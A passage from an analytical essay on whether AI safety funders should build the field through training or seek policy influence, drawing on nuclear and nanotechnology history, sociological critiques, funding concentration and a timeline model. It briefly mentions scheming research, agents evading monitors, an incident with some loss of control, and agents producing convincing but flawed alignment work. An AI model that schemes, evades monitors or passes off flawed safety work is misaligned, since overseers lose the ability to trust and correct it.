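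The consultants thought that inspections alone would not stop countries from secretly making bombs. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the world's uranium and other bomb materials and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still operate power stations using "denatured" fuel that supposedly couldn't be used in a weapon. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

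Zaidi and Dafoe think nobody could have drawn up this plan without a scientist, because the other members knew almost nothing about atomic energy. But the scientists were wrong to think denaturing would work, so the line they drew between safe and dangerous activities was less secure than they believed.

The scientists then lost control of the proposal. The government chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it to the United Nations, and he changed it before presenting it in June. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment and required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. The scientists disliked his appointment but had prepared no response, and they were not in President Truman's inner circle. They were also busy trying to keep American atomic energy under civilian rather than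 military control. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to spend time understanding politics and finding allies, which they suggest may matter more than a little extra scientific work. Dafoe had drawn a similar lesson about trusted access in his 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute. But their account of why the plan failed weakens the advice. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to attack. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking probably wouldn't have saved the plan. The scientists' access largely determined what the American government first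 considered proposing, but it could not secure Soviet agreement.

Less ambitious controls came later. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted. One study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

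### Molecular nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about molecular nanotechnology. He imagined tiny machines that would place atoms precisely enough to build almost anything. Muehlhauser found that Drexler and his supporters won a lot of media attention before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the established sciences closest to theirs.

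Chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought the newcomers a lot of money. They kept Drexler's supporters at a distance, so the new field lost its most natural source of recruits and research grants. In the early 2000s the American government put large sums into a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which largely excluded Drexler. The money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology.

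Muehlhauser saw a similar pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed the rules of their professional society to keep cryonicists out.

Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful, and Muehlhauser is very unsure whether the quarrels made any difference. If they did, the lesson is more about publicity than access to government, since Drexler never had much access to lose. The lesson also applies less to AI safety than it did in 2016. The leading AI companies now employ hundreds of safety staff, so machine-learning researchers have clearly not shut the field out.

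### What the comparisons cannot show

The conservative legal movement and molecular nanotechnology started with ideas, then attracted people, and then gained whatever access they could. The atomic bomb effort had people and access before it had a detailed plan.

| Case | First | Second | Third | Years from first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative legal movement | Ideas: economic analysis of law, 1940s | People: seminars, fellowships and student chapters, 1970s and 1980s | Access: government posts from 1981, more judges later | About 40 |
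| Control of the atomic bomb | People: physicists in the wartime bomb project, from 1941 | Access: Bohr's meetings with leaders, 1944 | Ideas: a detailed plan, March 1946 | About 5 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Ideas: Drexler's book, 1986 | People: a small group of supporters | Access: a federal programme, early 2000s, which largely excluded them | About 15 |

The dates depend partly on which events are counted. *Conservative Lawyers and "Public Interest Law"* (2005), a law-review article, dates conservative institution-building to around the time of Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, which would make the wait for government posts about 17 years. Nixon's appointments also show that access can come early and be of little use. Three cases with three different outcomes can't establish which order works best.

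People are also more likely to study fields that succeeded. Suppose 40 young fields had paid for fellowships and conferences, and ten of them had grown. A historian who wrote about those ten would find fellowships in every one and might never hear of the other 30. Muehlhauser included two fields that stayed small, which helps, but he needed cases with good published histories, and few people write books about fields that disappeared. Whether a field succeeded can also be disputed. A review of Teles's book, published by the Federalist Society itself, complained that he was determined to tell a success story when the battle for control of the law was still fairly one-sided.

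Another problem with the nuclear case is that people draw conflicting lessons from it. Of the 43 works on AI and nuclear governance that Hatz reviewed, one treats Baruch's failure as a warning against any plan that locks in one country's lead, while another revives the idea of international control. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, wants agreements that make it easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Hatz thinks such comparisons are still useful for ruling out bad ideas and making ambitious ones easier to discuss, even if AI is not much like the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend learning from how officials formed their beliefs at each step, because one large shock could have changed the outcome.

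Time is another difference. A funder who expects transformative AI within ten years can't wait twelve years for a few law students to reach Congress.

The older cases are also a poor guide to dealing with powerful companies that control the technology. Governments owned the bomb in 1946, and American doctors had largely neglected the questions that bioethicists took over. Businesses helped neoliberalism because they stood to gain from it. Environmentalists won against companies that opposed them, but those companies weren't training environmentalists or deciding what they could inspect. AI developers employ many of the field's researchers, control access to the most capable models and spend money on elections.

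AI safety groups that rely on AI developers are probably most like the first conservative law firms, whose business backers supported free markets except when a regulation benefited them. Horowitz told those firms to find other sources of money. AI safety groups can follow that advice more easily for salaries than for access to unreleased models, which only the developers can provide.

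## Sociological studies and outside criticism of the field

Chemists may have shut out molecular nanotechnology partly because its supporters had antagonised them. AI safety also has critics, and since about 2022 social scientists have studied it as a community, asking how its members recruit each other, who pays them and how their ideas reach governments. Most of these studies leave open whether the ideas are right.

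### How Ahmed and colleagues describe the field

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting people who worried about advanced AI, a tight-knit group on the edge of academic life. When Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began making large grants to such people in 2022, she wanted to know what a small, well-placed community would do with the money, as she told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). Her team examined this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal First Monday. They started with the fund's grants and the career advice of 80,000 Hours, she said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. They also studied web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

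Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. They also draw on longtermism, which is concerned with the far future, and on the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

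The paper opens with an imaginary computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Throughout, the student's friends, career advice and list of problems worth solving come from the same community. Forum posts don't go through peer review, and members quickly build on each other's work. Prizes shape what people study, since whoever runs a competition picks the question and decides which answers are good. Ahmed told Overthink that the field has its own pollsters, whose figures on public fear of AI go to journalists and officials.

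Funding also draws in outsiders. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. Ahmed thinks they saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the beliefs behind it.

Members of the community now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues think this guarantees the community a continuing say in debates about AI. If they are right, anyone who funds training is also funding influence, whether or not they intend to.

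This is a plausible account of how the ideas spread, though it doesn't measure how far they changed any decision. It also can't show that the ideas are wrong, because people with a well-founded worry would also need forums, funders and recruits. Ahmed says the community's think tanks and pollsters do what such bodies have always done. She also cites a graduate researcher, Mollie Gleiberman, who compares the community's structure to the Federalist Society's. Ahmed offers this as a criticism, but someone who had read Steven Teles for advice on building a field might welcome the comparison.

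The study gives a reason to discount agreement within the field. If *n* people make equally accurate forecasts and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), that is about three. So 100 researchers who learned about AI risk from the same few books and forums might provide little more evidence about its size than three researchers who formed their views independently.

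Ahmed was sceptical about the risks as well as the community. In 2024 she called the fears speculative and wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when that time had passed. The attack on Hugging Face has since involved some loss of control, but on a far smaller scale than the field fears.

### Later interviews and a map of co-authors

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, looked more closely at the funders. Taillandier had interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential-risk research and related circles between 2016 and 2021, and the team added 15 interviews on AI safety. They concluded that funders saw their main task in AI safety as creating academic expertise that didn't yet exist.

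In 2011 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because few people who ought to know the subject endorsed its mission. By 2016 he had decided that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or the institute's staff. Between 2016 and 2023 his organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus. Karnofsky may well have been right about the lack of experts, but a funder that believes no outside experts exist has less reason to worry when outsiders disagree.

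Taillandier and colleagues also found considerable disagreement. A computer science professor avoided the subject because he expected to lose his funding, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the movement's leaders had drifted away from its members by focusing on existential risk. It is therefore too simple to describe a single outlook, at least for the years before ChatGPT, when most of the interviews took place.

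*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is a much larger study of who works with whom, covering 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort papers and authors into safety, which they associate with control of powerful systems, and ethics, which covers harms such as bias in systems already in use. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of the ties between co-authors, 83.1% joined people in the same camp, whereas random pairing between two camps of similar size would give about half. A small minority of authors accounts for much of the collaboration between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected people, the same-camp share rose to 90.7%.

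The divide is probably real, but the 83.1% figure may exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in their network as mixed because their papers used both vocabularies. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed within their own camp. These two percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if there are only two camps, which suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to work with both camps.

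The network also omits preprints and forum posts, where much of the community Ahmed described publishes. Engineers who have never heard of effective altruism may have written many of the safety papers. So the study is better evidence of a split between two academic literatures than of a closed community around a few funders.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of safety and ethics experts, criticises the field's narrow range of methods. It says that existing fellowships train junior researchers effectively but reproduce the field's neglect of research on people. Major grant programmes have mostly paid for technical work, and until recently the leading companies focused more on what models can do than on how people use them. The study recommends that expert panels and parliamentary hearings be required to include people who use different methods, and that they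 treat the experiences of people harmed by AI as evidence. Safety researchers would then make up a smaller share of those consulted, but officials would learn sooner which advice other experts dispute.

### Insularity

Celia Ford's essay on the field's insularity, which Transformer published in late 2025, starts with a sympathetic account of why researchers left academia. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, according to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and reviewers are unpaid and overworked. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years won't want to wait. So researchers built their own training programmes, found their own donors and published on their own forums, chiefly LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. Even people who work in alignment professionally have to earn the trust of existing members by posting good work on LessWrong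 before they can join the Alignment Forum.

Ford thinks this speed has drawbacks. People who live and work together can mistake an idea that is popular in their group for a finding, and too many of them may choose the same topic. Her example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model do. Researchers in older branches of language technology complained that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering known methods. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Ford also cites a team who compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The team feared that researchers worried about scheming would over-interpret ambiguous behaviour, as people who hoped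 that apes could talk had done.

In the comments under the article on Transformer's site, one reader pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had held a conference for academics and offered £15 million in research grants, which covered only half the projects it wanted to support. The same reader said that most MATS fellows publish at major conferences. Another thought the criticism was several years out of date, because programmes no longer recruit mainly among effective altruists and BlueDot Impact advertises on LinkedIn. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford that the field has a start-up mentality and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

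The replies show more openness in recruiting than in reviewing. An advertisement on LinkedIn may find an engineer with no ties to the field, but if she then learns the subject from the usual mentors and publishes on the usual forum, nobody outside the field has checked her work. The claim about MATS would be a good answer if someone documented it, but MATS's own published figure counts forum posts and code together with papers, so it doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

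Some of the field's critics have a similar problem. The editors of the First Monday issue that included Ahmed's paper told Hendrix that its papers had struggled to get published elsewhere and that its contributors reviewed one another. They said earlier reviewers had objected to papers for being too negative about a community. That may be true, and safety researchers say much the same about academic journals.

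Researchers could keep most of the speed by publishing immediately and paying outside specialists to review the work afterwards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes something stricter, a code requiring researchers to share their data and materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests. This would help outsiders check results without knowing anyone in the field, but it would be awkward for work on biological weapons, where sharing the details is dangerous.

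### Power-seeking

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, withholding research, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. Every movement does some of this, but Ngo thought AI safety did more because its members feel unusual urgency, reason from consequences, and come from a fairly uniform elite.

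Outsiders can't read motives, so they judge such behaviour by who gains power from it, and they push back. Ngo's examples of this pushback were attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI would follow, and a movement for open-source AI. He expected the contest to become harder as more people realised that control of AI was worth fighting over, because some of them would be very good at such fights.

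Ngo's examples cover both strategies a funder might choose. Giving up lobbying to run fellowships would not address his criticism, because recruiting students looks like a bid for power too. He also sees a drawback in safety organisations' preference for staff who care deeply about the risks. The organisations have practical reasons for this, but to outsiders the jobs may seem reserved for believers.

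Ngo proposed three remedies. The first was to do more work that people would recognise as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing safeguards against anyone gaining too much power through AI. The second was to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because capable people will start to worry as the evidence grows. Finally, he wanted members to stop thinking it was their job to ensure that everything goes well, since that belief leads people to try to control others, and to aim instead for contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

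One reader later accepted the post's facts but did not find it useful. The reader argued that any subject that gets enough attention in American politics becomes polarised, and that AI safety advocates could not prevent this without electoral reform, however tactful they were. On this view, they have to choose between staying obscure and accepting polarisation. Another reader suggested becoming better at winning power struggles, and admitted that this was uncooperative.

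Events since then do not fully support either Ngo or the first reader. AI became prominent in American politics in 2026, yet Republicans and Democrats sponsored bills together after the Hugging Face attack, so polarisation by party was at least slower than the reader expected. Ngo's first remedy also looks harder to apply than he implied, because paying to inform the public is itself using money to gain influence, and opponents have described it that way. His advice about competence is easier to follow. A fellowship that places good analysts in government without testing their views on extinction gives critics less to object to, although its funder must accept that some of those analysts will oppose the policies it favours.

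### Dependence on a few funders

Ford reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, and that much of the remaining funding comes from donors with similar views. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving therefore tolerates at least some criticism from its grantees, but it also funds one of the main places where people criticise it.

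Dependence on one funder can discourage critics even if the funder never threatens them. Carla Cremer, in *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, wrote that the two lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over the paper, including one over whether donors would stop supporting them and their institutions. A reply assured them that raising these criticisms wouldn't count against them. Even if the assurance was sincere, rejected applicants usually can't tell why they were turned down, so the fear is likely to persist. Cremer wanted the movement to break up its large funding bodies, pay for critical work and give ordinary members some control over grants.

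The same concentration makes policy work easy to attack. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, crowding out other views. He gave no source for the figure in the interview. Politico had made a similar complaint about who pays government fellows. Ahmed objected to a lack of openness. She said she had seen people on the forums advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, whereas researchers who take money from an industry such as tobacco normally have to disclose it.

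Funders can answer that hardly anyone else was willing to pay, and that public research agencies still show little interest in alignment. That explains how funding became concentrated, but it is a weaker reason to keep it that way now that more donors are available. Many of the new donors made their money at AI companies, so an evaluator that replaced Coefficient Giving's grants with gifts from Anthropic shareholders might be less independent, even with more donors.

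### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. It described a sequence of events that followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, and it traced the people involved to the same circles. The table separates the newspaper's evidence from its conclusions.

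| What the article documents | What it infers | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu introduced a bill two days after the disclosure, and Jay Obernolte an amended one the same day. Anthropic ranks second and first on their lists of campaign contributors | Anthropic's allies in Congress helped the campaign | Obernolte was amending a bill that already existed, and donors often support politicians who already agree with them |
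| Two non-profits with ties to effective altruism helped to organise the AI employees' letter | The network orchestrated the protest | Organisers of large letters usually need help, and more than a thousand employees chose to sign |
| Investigators at METR and Redwood Research share past employers, donors and forums | Their report laid the groundwork for what followed | Few people outside these circles could have done the investigation |
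| The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread from a new account with no followers. Staff or allies of safety groups reposted it within 15 minutes | The network planned a media campaign | Coxon arranged the timing with the newspaper and may have warned a few sympathisers |

The timing of Coxon's thread is the best evidence of planning. He must have prepared the announcement with at least one newspaper, and some of the people who spread it so fast probably knew it was coming, so his fame was not purely spontaneous. But the article presents no message, plan or payment connecting his resignation to the bills, the letter and METR's report.

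The personal ties are weak evidence of coordination, despite their number. The article examines the backgrounds of seven people at Guidelight AI Standards (one of the letter's two organisers), METR and Redwood, and finds a link for each, through a job, a donation, a forum account or a marriage. If nine in ten people qualified for such work have a link of this kind, which seems possible in such a small field, seven of them picked at random would all have one 48% of the time.

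Some of the supposed allies also worked against each other, which a disciplined conspiracy would probably have avoided. Coxon targeted Anthropic, and a group with ties to the Anthropic-funded Public First ran advertisements against Obernolte's co-author, Lori Trahan. People in the field do prepare for incidents, as Rob Wiblin openly advises. The Stanford Review concedes that the recommended slowdown could reduce existential risk, then ends by questioning the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they are.

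Even so, most of the links it lists are the kind a sceptical member of Congress could find in an afternoon. If an organisation publishes its donors and its staff's relevant ties, as METR did with some of its own, opponents at least cannot present them as a discovery.

### Where independence matters most

A group that measures how often AI agents evade their monitors, and also campaigns for a bill on the subject, should expect opponents to treat the measurement as part of the campaign. It could hand the campaigning to a separate organisation, but this won't help much if the two share donors and staff move between them. Complete separation would also make it harder for researchers to learn from officials which measurements would be useful.

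Distrust does less damage when outsiders can check the work. If a fellow publishes a deception test that runs on a freely available model, a hostile reader can try it, and it hardly matters who paid for the fellowship. But nobody could repeat METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack without records that OpenAI controls, so readers had to decide whether to trust the investigators.

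A funder might therefore accept that much of basic technical research relies on one donor and shares one outlook, but pay more for independence in evaluation and policy advice. For example, it could give a university enough money for ten fellowships and get only six, with supervisors the funder didn't choose. Some of the six fellows might conclude that the funder exaggerates the risk. If one of the others later warned a sceptical senator about a particular model, the senator would have less reason to dismiss the warning as the funder's opinion.

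## How the time available changes the choice

The choice between training people and seeking influence depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives and how much safety research AI systems can do by then. An adviser can send a memo next week, but university fellows who start this year may need several years to become experts whom a sceptical senator would trust.

### Ord's case for building early

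The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people should enlarge a movement early and leave most work on specific problems until later, when the threats are closer and easier to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may then learn that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Recruiting carries much less of this risk because recruits can work on whatever turns out to matter. It also compounds, and Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought specific research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He offered these figures as plausible and showed no calculation.

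He made some exceptions. A movement needs early research to show that the risk is credible and to attract academics, and growing too fast could change its values or make it collapse. Some research also requires a long sequence of steps that extra people can't shorten by working in parallel, though he was least certain about this factor. A commenter added that a group which only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research.

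But Ord's argument doesn't favour field-building over influence. He lists political influence, alongside money and supporters, as a general-purpose resource worth gathering early if it takes little effort to keep. This resembles Carrick Flynn's advice to take positions early, and it has the same weakness, because influence is hard to save for later.

Ord was also planning for a long wait. In a survey he relied on, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was then 26 years away. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement-building to gathering flexible resources and finally to specialist technical work. In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum promoted the essay again and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into growth over the past decade and less into research. One reader who thought so said the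 movement still didn't have enough talent and power to address such large problems.

### A trainee and an adviser compared

A simple model with invented starting numbers shows how much the time available matters. Suppose a funder can support either one trainee or one adviser until very capable AI arrives, at the same yearly cost. The trainee needs two years to become productive and then does one researcher-year of work every year. If *T* years remain, she contributes *T* − 2 researcher-years, which is one if *T* is three and eight if *T* is ten.

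Now suppose she also trains others. She takes on a newcomer as soon as she is productive, another when the first has finished, and everyone she trains does the same. The number of productive researchers then doubles every two years, and over ten years they contribute 30 researcher-years instead of eight. Over three years the total is still one researcher-year, because nobody she trains is ready in time.

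Doubling is too optimistic for a field short of mentors. If each researcher needs three more years of experience before supervising anyone, the trainee's first recruit becomes productive after seven years and her second after nine, and the ten-year total falls from 30 to 12. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so doubling the number of fellows would take roughly 100 more mentors. Organisers can also be scarce. In Bogotá, 179 people applied to a local research event that cost only $104 per participant, but according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the organisers' time limited everything.

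The adviser can start at once, but she makes a difference only when an important decision comes up. Let *p* be the chance of such a decision in any year, and *b* the value of her improvement to it, measured in researcher-years. If *p* is 10% and *b* is 5, she contributes an average of half a researcher-year per year, or 0.5*T* in total. Her actual contribution depends heavily on luck, because there is a 73% chance that no important decision comes up in three years and a 35% chance that none does in ten.

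The two are equally valuable when *T* − 2 = *pbT*, so the break-even point is *T* = 2/(1 − *pb*), or four years. If three years remain, the adviser is more valuable, by 1.5 to 1. If ten remain, the trainee is more valuable, by 8 to 5, even if she never trains anyone. The table shows the break-even point in years when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Trainee never mentors | Mentors as soon as she is productive | Mentors after three more years |
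|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training takes four years | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Adviser is worth half as much | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Adviser is worth twice as much | Never | 6 | 9 |
| Half of trainees and recruits would have entered anyway | Never | About 7 | 10 |

"Never" means that the adviser stays ahead however much time remains. Doubling her value has this effect if the trainee never mentors, and so does halving the share of trainees who would not have entered otherwise. Her value is much less certain than that share, which plausibly ranges from about 20% to 80%, a factor of four. By contrast, *b* could be zero if nobody reads the memo, or several hundred if it saves a good law. After the summer of 2026, a 10% yearly chance of an important decision looks low for Washington. That raises *p*, but it doesn't show that another adviser would improve the decision.

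So the adviser's value affects the result most, and no one can measure it. Expressing it in researcher-years makes a funder state how many years of research a better law would be worth, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing a career with a decision.

Assuming equal costs is unfair to some programmes. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that the camp, a short introductory programme, spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. If other funders then pay the researcher's salary for years, the camp's donors get a bargain, but the other funders could have spent that salary money on advisers.

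Trainees also become productive gradually. In the discussion under *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one participant points out that students do more in the final year of a PhD than in the early ones. If the trainee produces half a researcher's output in her second year, the break-even point falls from four years to three.

### What current forecasts imply

Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI is 2038, though he couldn't rule it out within nine months. The two are forecasting different milestones, which may explain some of the gap.

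Someone who planned only for Kokotajlo's median would have about four years, which is the break-even point, but training comes out ahead under his full forecast. That forecast implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If those cases leave 1.5, 4, 8 and 15 years, a trainee who never mentors can expect to contribute 4.6 researcher-years and the adviser 3.2. The trainee has a 63% chance of getting no more than four years, but she contributes enough in the longer cases to raise her average above the adviser's.

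This calculation treats a researcher-year as equally valuable whenever it happens. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much good the effort would do if that scenario came true. People who favour focusing on short timelines say that effort matters more there because few others would be working on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they don't settle whether short timelines deserve more weight. In the example, effort in the shortest scenario would have to matter about seven and a half times as much as in the others for the adviser to catch up. Someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the next two years might accept a multiple that large.

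Ord now worries that people working on AI risk are neglecting slow projects. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. He wants governments to hedge against early arrival while also building institutions, movements and treaties that may take many years. One critic agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates but thought most people should concentrate on short timelines, partly because work designed for short timelines usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while the reverse is less often true. For example, a clear rule on incident reports will probably still help in 2038, but a doctoral programme that produces its first graduates in 2032 can't help in 2029.

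### Short timelines and quick training

In the comments on *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas said when he would leave his default mix of approaches, which included network-building. If timelines were extremely short and the chance of aligning AI were reasonably good, he would switch to the Anticipatory and Pivotal Engineering approaches. The Anticipatory approach means making policy now for far more capable AI. Pivotal Engineering means preparing to align the first AGI on the first attempt and then taking some decisive action against unsafe systems. If the chance of alignment were extremely low, he would try to delay or prevent AGI.

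Half of Maas's first switch is technical work, and network-building drops out, so "short timelines favour influence", as people sometimes summarise this kind of view, is incomplete. A short deadline favours people who are already useful, and neither an experienced alignment researcher nor a former congressional aide needs two years of training. Influence has an advantage only if the field can find more experienced advisers than experienced researchers, and employers report shortages of both. Maas also held the rule only weakly.

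Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded ML4Good in 2022, argues that field-building can be worthwhile even if timelines are short, because it compounds quickly. He points to at least 12 communities founded by alumni of ML4Good's bootcamps. By his account, one of them, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, started from nothing in July 2024 and now has more than 350 members and six people in full-time AI safety roles. Segerie has argued elsewhere that the main bottleneck is political will rather than research, and he does not oppose work on influence.

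The number of members is weak evidence of growth. The hub, BAISH, lists two chat groups on its website, one with more than 190 members and one with more than 140. It describes the two together as more than 200 students and researchers, so the figure of 350 may count some people twice. The six jobs matter more, though some of the people who got them might have found similar work without the hub.

Segerie's strongest evidence is about the length of training. An eight-day bootcamp may be enough for an experienced engineer who needs to learn what the problems are and whom to ask for a job, though it can't turn a beginner into a researcher. If the engineer is fully productive after six months, the model's break-even point falls from four years to one. Compounding is harder to speed up because it depends on alumni becoming mentors and organisers. A mentor who can judge whether a project is worth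 doing probably needs more than a bootcamp and a year's experience. So if only three years remain, a funder could still reasonably pay experienced people to change careers, but should expect little from the people they go on to train.

### When AI systems do safety research

A trainee's research career could also end before very capable AI arrives, if AI systems learn to do her job first. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported the clearest evidence so far that this could happen. They studied ten "alignment failures", ways a model behaves badly, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

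For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the faulty behaviour out of a small open model, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could build on one another's results. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

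For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in most of the simulated conversations used as a further check.

The researchers then paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

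The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The humans couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, while the humans proposed about four, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how well that method works. The 28 people may not represent the strongest researchers, who often work at frontier developers with more time and equipment. The results cover only failures that existing tests can measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

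Even so, agents were much cheaper than human researchers, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, while one person's eight-hour day costs $1,200.

### Whether trainees lose or gain value

One inference is that junior labour will lose much of its value. Fellowships teach many people to read the literature, try a training method and measure the result, which is what these agents did. Steering by experienced people didn't improve the agents' work either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well.

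Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with very little human help. In April, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Managers had already told MATS that they expected to need fewer junior staff for routine work.

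In the model, automating junior research would reduce the trainee's contribution more than the adviser's. If ten years remain before very capable AI but AI agents replace junior researchers after four, the trainee contributes two researcher-years instead of eight. The adviser still contributes five, unless agents replace her too.

The opposite inference is that people who can direct and check automated research will become more valuable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for this. Much alignment research is "fuzzy", with no test that shows whether an answer is right, and people often find it hard to judge. Agents could therefore produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next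 model was safe. This might be worse than failing to find a solution, because a developer that knows it has failed can at least wait.

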